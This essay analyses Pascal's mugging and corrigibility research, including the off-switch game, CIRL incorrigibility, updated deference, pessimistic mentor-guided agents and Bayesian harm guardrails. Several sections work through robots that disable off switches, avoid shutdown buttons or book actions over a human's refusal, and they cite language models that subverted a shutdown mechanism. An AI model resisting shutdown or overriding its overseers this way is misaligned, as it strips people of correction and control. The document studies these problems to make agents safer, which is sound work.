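One reply is that refusing might bring an equally huge reward. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, develop this into a "many muggers" response, on which Pascal can discount the offer if refusing might bring him any of many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned. This works only if the possibilities balance almost exactly. If 10^30 days are at stake and paying makes them more probable by just 10^-20, paying gains 10 billion days in expectation. Exact balance would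 be a coincidence, because the mugger's promise is probably at least slight evidence that he will keep it.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks for a pint of beer and makes his case without claiming magical powers. He appeals to realistic estimates of how everyday actions might, with minuscule probability, affect humanity's long-term future.

### Putting a limit on utility

Suppose an agent values saving n lives at n/(n + 1,000,000). This value never reaches 1, so every expected utility is finite. Saving one life is worth about a millionth. An offer that succeeds with probability 10^-16 is worth at most 10^-16, however many lives the mugger promises to save, so the agent would rather save one life for certain.

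But this agent would also rather save a billion lives for certain than have a 99.9% chance of saving a billion times as many. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that bounded utility requires implausible caution of this kind. Bounded utility can also make the agent's choices depend on things it can't affect. Suppose the agent is almost certain that a trillion good lives exist in other galaxies and count towards n, but gives a probability of one in a million to those lives not existing. If they exist, saving one more life adds only about 10^-18 to utility. The agent can either save 1,000 people if the distant lives exist, or one person if they don't. The first option is worth about 10^-15 and the second about 10^-12, so the agent picks the second, which will almost certainly save nobody.

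So a limit on utility can itself make an agent act on a remote hypothesis. A designer could apply the limit only to the difference the agent makes, not to the total, but Beckstead and Thomas cite objections to this too.

Bounding utility doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* points out that utility must also be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/n for first pressing a button at step n. It can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever, so no policy is best. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) relies on both conditions in a model where programs design their successors. Even if nearly all programs come to have the same fitness, a small chance of a single catastrophic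 program can drive expected utility towards minus infinity. This can't happen if the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously with fitness.

For an artificial agent, a limit on reward still looks like the best remedy. A designer has to choose a reward scale anyway, and AIXI's rewards already lie between 0 and 1. The limit leads to odd choices mainly when the agent is close to it, so it matters what the designer counts towards the limit.

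### Ignoring small probabilities

Another remedy is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero when choosing an action. The philosopher Bradley Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter. Monton argues that maximizing expected value works well over many repetitions, but people live only once. At a probability of 10^-16, someone who accepted one offer every second would wait over 300 million years, on average, for the first success. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, replies that this argument is weaker in ethics, because many people's choices together determine how well the world goes. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* also counts protection from the mugger as a benefit of discounting.

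Discounting hypotheses below a probability threshold conflicts with the rule that no hypothesis should have a probability of zero. A designer can partly avoid this conflict by having the agent discount them only when it chooses an action. The agent then still assigns the mugger's hypothesis a probability of 10^-16, and evidence can raise that probability above the threshold. But the agent has no reason to look for that evidence, because it ignores whatever it would gain if the hypothesis were true.

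The threshold also excludes too much. With the universal prior and a threshold of one in a million, an agent would begin by ignoring every program of 20 bits or more, which probably includes every realistic description of its environment. It could add up the probabilities of similar hypotheses before applying the threshold, but the result would depend on how it grouped them. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about outcomes. "Ten happy years" may have a probability of 1/2, while each detailed way of spending those years has a negligible one. Repeated risks cause a similar problem, since an agent that ignores a daily one-in-a-million risk of disaster will face a total risk of about 0.4% over ten years.

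Tail discounting is a proposed improvement on simply ignoring improbable outcomes. It ignores the most extreme outcomes at each end of the distribution, except to break ties. It doesn't depend on how finely the agent divides the outcomes, but the value it assigns to a gamble still jumps sharply at the threshold. A chance of saving 10^80 lives can be worth less than a chance of saving one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled threshold, arguing that very small probabilities violate an unstated assumption of expected utility theory, but concedes that the choice remains somewhat arbitrary.

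### Lower priors for larger promises

A designer could lower the prior of any hypothesis that promises a huge payoff and leave the agent's decision rule unchanged. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty" of this kind in response to Yudkowsky's original post. If one person's decision determines the fate of N others, very few people can be in that position. The hypothesis that you are one of them should therefore have a prior of around 1/N, which cancels the N in the payoff.

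Hiller and Hasan test a similar idea in a new dialogue. Their Pascal gives a promise of x happy days a probability of 1/(10^6 × (x + 1,000)) of being kept, so its expected value is always less than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that, whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues silently promise the same. Pascal had assumed that the mugger would promise x days with probability 2^-x. The colleagues cancel this factor, so Pascal's expected gain now diverges. It stays infinite even when divided by 1,000 quadrillion to reflect how unlikely the story about the colleagues is. Pascal can escape by switching to a probability that shrinks exponentially with x, but the mugger objects that Pascal's only reason for the new formula is that it lets him keep his wallet.

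De Blanc's theorem explains why Pascal has to keep changing his formula for assigning probabilities. Suppose an agent considers every computable environment and has an unbounded, computable utility function. Its expected utilities converge only if its prior gives some environments less weight than any computable formula would. A penalty based on the true payoff can make the weights low enough, but no program can work out in general how large a payoff another program will produce.

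A strong penalty also makes the agent slow to learn. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* reports Yudkowsky's objection that a leverage penalty could suppress hypotheses about enormous payoffs even when the agent ought to take them seriously. For N = 10^100, the agent needs about 332 bits of evidence to reach even odds, and a good set of instruments could supply that much. For 3↑↑↑↑3, the observable universe couldn't hold enough evidence.

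Yudkowsky considers penalizing hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. This would let an agent dismiss the mugger's threat, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, because simulating a backdrop takes much less computation. The mugger's threat gives no independent reason to believe the galaxies are a backdrop.

### Recklessness, timidity or intransitivity

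Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty doesn't depend on expected utility. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives him ten years with probability 0.999, then to exchange that one for a ticket that gives him a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
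|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^-21 |

Each trade looks like a good one, but together they exchange a certain year for almost certain death. Any way of ranking such gambles must have one of three features:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain gain, however good, and any positive probability, however small, there is a finite prize large enough to make the gamble better.
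- **Timidity:** at some point, even a tiny drop in probability outweighs any finite increase in the prize.
- **Intransitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

An agent that maximizes expected utility is reckless exactly when its utility has no upper limit. An upper limit on utility makes an agent timid, and so does a probability threshold. A payoff penalty only makes the agent doubt that the devil will deliver, so the agent is still reckless and would accept all 50,000 trades if it could verify the odds.

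Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument against timidity that starts from a small chance. A raffle has a probability of 0.1 of saving 1,000 lives. Changing the prize so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save only 999 seems to make the raffle better. Each further change multiplies the larger prize by ten and reduces the smaller one by one life. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a probability of 0.099 of saving 10^1,003 lives, and otherwise saves none. A timid agent must at some point reject such a change.

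Recklessness is hard to accept too. The St Petersburg game offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, so its expected utility is infinite. A reckless agent therefore prefers the game to every one of its possible results, and would give up its winnings, whatever they were, to play again. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for any reckless theory, using only transitivity and the principle that a gamble is at least as good as another if it never turns out worse. The same assumptions imply that a reckless agent must also prefer any positive real probability of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff.

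### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. He compares spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life with spending it on research that has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He thinks the research is better, even if its chance of success is one in 10^100, and he argues for this without assuming that people should maximize expected value.

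One argument is that doubling every payoff shouldn't change which of two gambles is better. The agent that values n lives at n/(n + 1,000,000) violates this principle. It prefers a 90% chance of saving two people to saving one for certain, but prefers saving a billion for certain to a 90% chance of saving two billion. Someone can keep the principle and reject fanaticism only by accepting jumps like the one at a discounting threshold. Wilkinson adds that nobody knows their probabilities precisely enough to say which side of such a jump they are on.

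His other main argument concerns the distant past. Suppose an agent thinks a long shot is no better than a certain gain, and would think so whatever total value past events had. If the agent is uncertain about that total in the right way, adding it to both options makes the long shot stochastically dominate the certain gain, which means the long shot is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Preferring the dominant option is a very weak requirement, so the agent must prefer the long shot, even though it knows it would lose this preference if it learned the total, whatever it was.

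Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds neither this argument nor Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant events persuasive. The general principles behind these arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, though weaker versions can still support it.

Wilkinson's cases show that timid preferences are strange. But his main principle compares gambles with known probabilities and finitely many outcomes, whereas an agent with an open-minded prior has to sum over infinitely many outcomes. If the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, de Blanc's theorem means it has no finite expected utilities to compare. Fanaticism may therefore be right about a particular bet and still be useless as a design for such an agent.

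### Infinitesimal probabilities and infinite payoffs

An agent that gives the mugger's hypothesis an infinitesimal probability will refuse any finite promise, even when the mugger is telling the truth and offers plenty of ordinary evidence. But with infinitely many hypotheses, the expected payoff can still be infinite. In the fair lottery on the whole numbers, each ticket has an infinitesimal probability of 1/α. If ticket k wins k days, every prize is finite, but the average prize among the first n tickets is (n + 1)/2, so the expected prize is (α + 1)/2, which is infinite. To keep the expected payoff finite, the designer still has to limit the payoffs or give less weight to the hypotheses that promise more.

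A single mugger can also promise an infinite reward, as in Pascal's wager, which offers believers an eternity in heaven. If the reward is worth ∞, half of it is still ∞, so tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is as good as believing. Hyperreal utilities avoid this, because half of an infinite hyperreal number α is smaller than α. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses them to give exact values to the wager and the St Petersburg game. The first n possible results of the game add n to its expected value, so the total can be the infinite number α. A version that always pays one extra unit is then worth α + 1, which correctly makes it better than the original game.

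With infinite payoffs, however, an infinitesimal probability no longer guarantees a refusal:

| Days promised | Expected days at probability 10^-16 | Expected days at probability 1/α |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 100 | infinitesimal |
| α | infinite | 1 |
| α² | infinite | α |

If α is infinite and Pascal assigns a probability of 1/α to the mugger keeping his promise, a promise of α days is a fair trade for Pascal's wallet, and a promise of α² days is worth infinitely more than the wallet. Pascal could lower his probability to 1/α³, but the mugger could then offer α⁴ days, just as he could outweigh any ordinary positive probability with a large enough finite offer.

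*Evaluating the Infinite* notes that infinite values also conflict with the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. But if A is worth an infinite amount α, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, any gamble with a positive real probability of A is worth more than B. The axiom can survive if it allows infinitesimal probabilities, since a 1/α chance of A is worth exactly 1. Hájek and Jackson discuss Pascal's wager with infinitesimal and imprecise probabilities, among other kinds, and find problems with each.

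### Promises and threats under maximin

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal gives the mugger a range of probabilities, from barely above zero to 10^-16. If Pascal treats this range as a credal set, his answer depends on his decision rule and on whether the mugger makes a promise or a threat. Suppose 10^18 days of happiness or of misery are at stake, and the wallet is still worth one day.

| Mugger's offer | Expected result of paying | Expected result of refusing | Maximin choice |
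|---|---|---|---|
| Happy days if Pascal pays | −1 to 99 | 0 | Refuse |
| Misery if Pascal refuses | −1 | −100 to 0 | Pay |

Under maximin, Pascal turns down the promise but gives in to the threat. E-admissibility and maximality permit either answer in both cases, so they don't protect him.

A second stranger can reverse Pascal's choice by threatening him with 10^20 days of misery if he pays, where the threat has the same range of probabilities. The worst case for paying is then about −10,000, so he refuses. His choice depends on which remote hypothesis involves the most harm. If that harm has no limit, every action may have a worst case of minus infinity, and maximin gives him no way to choose between them. The robust-bandit results avoid this problem by using bounded rewards.

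Representing more ignorance can make the problem worse. If Pascal raises the upper end of his probability range from 10^-16 to 10^-10, the worst expected outcome of refusing the original threat falls from −100 to −100 million days. A maximin agent would then pay a stranger a million times as much because it knew less about them.

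## Uncertainty about goals and how it makes an agent cautious

In Pascal's mugging, Pascal knows how much he values a happy day and is unsure only whether the mugger will deliver. The designer of an AI agent often can't specify the agent's values, because nobody knows how to write down everything that people want. One response is to treat the goal as another hypothesis. The agent starts with a prior over reward functions, which assign a reward to each action in each situation, and updates it by watching what people do.

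Inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals from their actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that it always needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions. This model supplies the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent thinks that a woman wants either tea or coffee, gives each a prior of 1/2, and assumes that she picks the drink she wants 90% of the time. After she picks tea once, the odds that she wants tea are 9 to 1, and after she picks it again they rise to 81 to 1.

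### Why behaviour may never reveal the goal

Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. Some differences between them are harmless, such as adding 5 to every reward, which leaves the best action unchanged. Others matter when circumstances change. A man who takes the train to work every day may love trains, hate driving or have no car, and these explanations predict different choices once someone lends him a car. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that observations from several environments can reduce this ambiguity.

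A single choice can leave an agent uncertain about a person's goal, however reliable the person is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for cases where every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. Suppose a woman wants either tea in particular or any hot drink, and the only hot drinks are tea and coffee. If she wants tea in particular, she always picks tea, and if she wants any hot drink, she picks tea half the time. If the agent starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely, seeing her pick tea raises the probability that she wants tea in particular from 1/2 to only 2/3.

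Watching more choices would eventually separate those two goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that no amount of observation removes. They explain behaviour by a pair of unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into actions, including all the person's biases. At least three pairs fit a woman who always picks tea:

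| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | Picks what she wants most |
| Coffee | Picks what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | Picks tea whatever she wants |

All three predict tea with certainty, so the odds between them never change. In fact, any reward function fits any behaviour under some planner, such as one that ignores the reward function.

A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't help. The second pair is the first with a minus sign added to both the reward function and the planner. If the two signs add five bits to the description, the odds against the second pair start at 32 to 1 and never change. The third pair needs only a description of what the woman does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that in any reasonable programming language, pairs of this kind are among the shortest that fit, and shorter than the pair most people would consider correct. They acknowledge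 that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a reasonable language, which was also a problem for the universal prior.

An agent that can't identify the reward function may lose a lot. Suppose one of two buttons is worth 1 and the other −1, and the agent has no idea which is which. If it presses the wrong button, it gets 2 less than if it had pressed the right one. It can limit its average loss to 1 by tossing a coin, but it can't do better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the agent does, its regret (its loss compared with the best choice) under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

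Their solution is for the designer to assume something that observation can't establish, for example that people usually pick what they want. This seems reasonable, since people constantly make such assumptions about one another and mostly agree on them. But no simple assumption will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate note that most methods assume people discount future rewards at a constant rate, although experiments suggest otherwise. They also cite evidence that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

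### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the goal also has an advantage, because it can give an agent a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that works for a human but doesn't know exactly what she wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

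| Robot's choice | If the action is worth 10 | If it is worth −20 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an informed human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot asks, because she will allow the action only if it is good for her. If U is the action's value to her, the advantage of asking over the next best choice is

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

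The first term is what the robot would give up by switching itself off, here 0.6 × 10 = 6. The second term is the harm it would risk by acting, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

If the robot gives the −20 hypothesis a probability of zero, acting and asking are both worth 10, so asking has no advantage. Even a slight doubt about the human's judgment then makes acting the better choice. If the robot thinks she would wrongly stop a good action 1% of the time, asking is worth 9.9, so it acts without her permission. If she presses the switch, the robot concludes that she made a mistake, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

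Suppose instead that the robot has its original probabilities, and she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off if e is below about 43%. A robot that is confident the action is good will ask only if her error rate is much lower. If she errs 2% of the time, the robot asks only if it gives the −20 hypothesis a probability above about 1%.

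A robot shouldn't always let people switch it off. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an adult who reasons well but imperfectly, a robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain about what the adult wants. A system that predicts the adult's preferences as single numbers, with no measure of uncertainty, may therefore disable the switch.

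A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. A robot that was more uncertain than that asked more readily but chose worse actions to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available.

### Misleading answers

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a confident robot may act without asking a human if there is even a small chance that the answer will be wrong. Rob, a robot assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking has an expected utility of 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her first has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If the answer Rob hears is wrong with probability e, this falls to 40.5 −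 41e, so he books without asking once e is above about 1.2%. The answer could be wrong because Rob mishears Alice, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. For any error rate above zero, Rob will not ask if he is confident enough that booking is good for her.

This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information never has negative expected value, because deferring means doing what Alice says as well as learning what she says. At an error rate of 2%, if Rob could hear Alice refuse and still choose for himself, he would think there was about a 16% chance that she really wanted the hotel. Booking would then have an expected utility of about 2.8, so he would book despite her refusal.

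Neth agrees that Rob is right to trust a well-founded belief over an unreliable answer, if his prior is reasonable. But the off switch was supposed to protect Alice when the designer had got Rob's goal wrong, and a prior over her preferences may be just as hard to get right as a reward function. This seems a decisive objection to calling deference guaranteed. Goal uncertainty is still useful, since a robot with moderate doubts would ask in most cases.

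### Errors in the prior over rewards

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the designer does make such a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which. With probability 10%, a programming error flips a sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

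The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action, so it acts whatever the human says. If θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time, the human loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, more than she can gain in all the other cases together. A shutdown button doesn't help. The robot may learn something about θ when she orders a shutdown, but it still expects continuing to be better for either value.

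Carey then considers several repairs:

- If the robot's code forces it to obey a shutdown order, the human can get an average of 0.9 from the game. But if there is a way to avoid the place where the button works, the faulty robot takes it.
- If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it also shuts down when nothing is wrong.
- If shutting down pays exactly what the robot expected to earn by continuing, it leaves the button alone when avoiding it has a small cost, but avoids it when doing so brings a small gain.

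The faulty robot assigned no probability to its own sign being wrong. Suppose it had assigned that error a probability of 10%, and the human orders a shutdown by mistake at most 1% of the time. One order would then have raised the odds that the sign was wrong to more than 5 to 1, and the robot would have stopped. But a designer would have to anticipate every such error. Carey therefore prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, carefully checked piece of code, so that it works even if the prior is wrong.

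### Fully updated deference

Even with a good prior, the robot has less reason to ask as it learns. *Human Control* (2023) quotes a definition of a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists outside correction. The LessWrong entry *Updated deference* explains why uncertainty about goals may not keep an agent corrigible. People might tell an AI that it should let them switch it off because they know more about its true goal than it does. But the AI can do better by first learning what they know, and then it has no further reason to defer.

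Suppose the robot in the off-switch game has watched the human for years, and its probability for the −20 hypothesis has fallen to one in 100,000. Asking now avoids an expected loss of 0.0002, so the robot stops asking if the delay would lose more than that. This does no harm if the robot's conclusion is correct.

*Updated deference is not a strong argument*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, defends the approach and discusses an AI that considers three utility functions, none of which is the human's true one. A commenter on the reply says that the approach still needs a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers wanted corrigibility because they doubted that anyone could design such a procedure.

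The earlier results support the doubters. If the true reward function isn't among the robot's hypotheses, the robot can become confident in the closest false one. Uncertainty that no evidence can remove isn't much protection either. Suppose a woman picks tea, and the robot can't tell whether she wants tea or wants coffee and picks the opposite of what she wants. Asking her won't help, because she would say "tea" in both cases.

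### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

An agent can also be cautious by planning for hypotheses it considers unlikely. Yoshua Bengio gives an example in his talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. A robot faces two doors, and two theories fit everything it has seen. Under one theory, going left kills people and going right leads to cake. Under the other, going left leads to cake and going right does nothing. If the theories are equally probable and the robot picks one at random to believe, it will kill people a quarter of the time. If it considers both theories, it goes right, which kills no one under either.

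Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that does this with infinitely many theories. Rewards are part of what the agent observes, so each of its world models also predicts what will be rewarded. At each step:

1. The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until together they have more than a fraction β of the total, such as 95%.
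2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among those models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of a human mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. If this beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. Their main result concerns events that have never happened. Let E be any such event, for instance a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent never makes E happen for the first time by its own choice is at least

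1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior of the true environment, and c × w is the prior of a copy of that environment in which all rewards stop forever once E happens. The copy predicts the same percepts as the true environment until E happens, so evidence never counts against it before then. If β is high enough, the copy always stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or hands the decision to the mentor.

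Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior used the same kind of trap to stop AIXI from exploring. Here the trap protects people, and the designer doesn't need to describe E or even think of it.

The guarantee requires extreme pessimism. Suppose that describing E takes 20 more bits than describing the true environment, so that c is about one in a million, and that the agent has watched the mentor long enough for w to be 1/2. For a 99% guarantee, β must be about 0.999999995. An agent this pessimistic avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, a cure would be unprecedented, so the agent would probably leave it to the mentor.

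The agent can do better than the mentor, though. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2. However high β is, the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

The guarantee requires that the agent's hypothesis classes include the true environment and the mentor's policy, each with positive weight. The true rewards must stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent doesn't ask for help forever. A program must also be able to recognize E within the computing limits that define the class. No real computer could run the agent with a large class of models, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal to approximate.

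### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, leave the agent as it is and add a guardrail that can reject its actions. The guardrail estimates how probable harm is under each theory that still fits the evidence. Suppose four theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action causes harm | Product |
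|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The ordinary Bayesian estimate is the sum of the products, about 4.6%. If the guardrail rejects actions with more than a 10% chance of harm, it would allow this one. But if theory C is true, the real chance is 30%.

One of Bengio and colleagues' rules uses the theory with the largest product, which here is C. They prove that with enough data, this theory's estimate of harm will be at least as high as the true one. The proof requires the observations to be independent draws from one distribution and the theories to be distinct, and it doesn't establish how much data is enough.

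Another rule works for any kind of data. The guardrail goes down the list in order of posterior probability, and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including it. With α at 5%, it keeps A, B and C. With α at 1%, it also keeps D. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time and for every action:

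P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

This requires a very small α if the true theory had a small prior. With a prior of 2^-20 and a δ of 1%, α must be below about one in 100 million. The guardrail must then keep theories that the evidence has made very improbable, and a single one that predicts harm is enough to block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 pulls. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected little and the machine often exploded. In between, it did slightly better than the ordinary Bayesian estimate in some cases and slightly worse in others, so the theoretical guarantee brought no clear practical gain in this test. The prior was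 uniform over all the possible reward rules, including the true one, which made the test easier for the ordinary estimate.

The bound is more useful when evidence can't separate two theories. Suppose one theory describes when harm happens and another describes when the system records harm. Their predictions match while the records are accurate, so the evidence doesn't shift the posterior towards the correct one. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both. If tampering with the records is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

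Cohen and Hutter's agent needs a trustworthy mentor but no definition of harm. The guardrail can work without a mentor if people supply data or instructions from which it can learn what counts as harm. Both guarantees fail if the prior gives the truth zero probability. The guardrail's posterior would then settle on the theories that best predict the observations, and these could be badly wrong about harm.

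Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems and suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations. Kosoy's incomplete hypotheses are an obvious candidate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the harm bounds in its proposal for a "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to building agents.

### Sets of goals

Both designs use a kind of worst-case reasoning over a set of hypotheses. A designer could go further and replace the prior over goals with a credal set. In the basic off-switch game, the robot still defers to an informed human because, whatever she wants, asking her is at least as good as acting or switching itself off. But Neth warns that agents with imprecise probabilities sometimes avoid information, and the argument for deferring may not hold when the human is unreliable.

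Suppose the robot's probability for the −20 hypothesis ranges from 0 to 0.2, and it uses maximin.

| Robot's choice | Worst case if she errs 2% of the time | Worst case if she errs between 0% and 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 7.8 | 2 |

The robot asks if it knows that she is reliable, but acts without asking if it has little idea how reliable she is. It would also act if it used a single prior in the middle of both ranges, since acting would then score 7 and asking 6.25, so the set offers no extra protection here.

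Maximin also has trouble comparing goals. Take two actions and two possible goals:

| | Goal A | Goal B | Worst case | Worst case after adding 10 to goal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action X | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Action Y | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Adding 10 to every reward under goal B doesn't change what a person with that goal would do, so an agent can't learn from behaviour whether the 10 belongs there. But adding it changes the maximin choice from Y to X. An agent that maximises expected utility with a probability of 1/2 on each goal picks X with or without the 10, though multiplying one goal's rewards by 10 can change its choice. The off-switch game avoids the problem with added constants by fixing the value of switching off at 0 under every goal.

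The problem is worse if the set includes both a reward function and its exact opposite, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests it might. An action worth 8 under one is worth −8 under the other. An agent that chooses by worst case will then pick the action whose value is closest to zero under both, which usually means doing nothing. A Bayesian agent with odds of 32 to 1 against the reversed reward function would still act.

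The online discussion *Is infra-Bayesianism applicable to value learning* is about how an agent can plan for the worst case while it is still learning the utilities that define "worst". Infra-Bayesian agents already average across hypotheses, so a designer could have the agent average over goals and assume the worst only about the parts of the environment that each hypothesis leaves open. This seems better than assuming the worst about goals too, because evidence about goals comes from people, and most people don't plan as though an opponent controlled everything they can't predict.

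The goals an agent infers from a person's behaviour also depend on how it assumes that person makes decisions. Suppose a woman drives to a concert and thinks the risk of dying on the way is one in a million. If the agent models her correctly, it can infer only that she values her life at less than a million concerts. If it assumes that she plans for a worst case of one in a thousand, it will conclude that she values her life at less than a thousand concerts.

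### Infinitesimal doubts and absolute priorities

An infinitesimal prior for the −20 hypothesis has slightly more effect than a prior of zero. If the prior is ε and the human never errs, acting is worth 10 − 30ε and asking is worth 10 − 10ε, so the robot asks. But a one-in-a-billion chance that the human wrongly stops a good action outweighs this advantage, and so does any ordinary penalty for asking. An infinitesimal prior also makes Cohen and Hutter's agent less cautious. If the world in which an accident ends all rewards has only infinitesimal weight, the models with ordinary weight already cover any ordinary fraction β, so the agent never considers that world.

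*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) puts the infinite difference in the utilities instead. In its model, obeying a shutdown order has absolute priority over the robot's task, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for evading the order. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which some language models subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most of the models did this more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence.

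Giving obedience absolute priority works well when each action clearly obeys or evades the order, but less well when actions only change the probability of obedience. A robot that could lower its chance of missing a future order from 2 in a billion to 1 in a billion would abandon any task to do so. The task would influence its choices only when two actions had exactly the same probability of obedience, which would rarely happen.

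Benavoli and colleagues also argue for letting people say that they can't compare two options. Companies often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and the person usually has to pick one. Someone who can't compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can rank all the options will treat the reversal as an error and underestimate her reliability. In the off-switch game, this gives the robot less reason to ask her.
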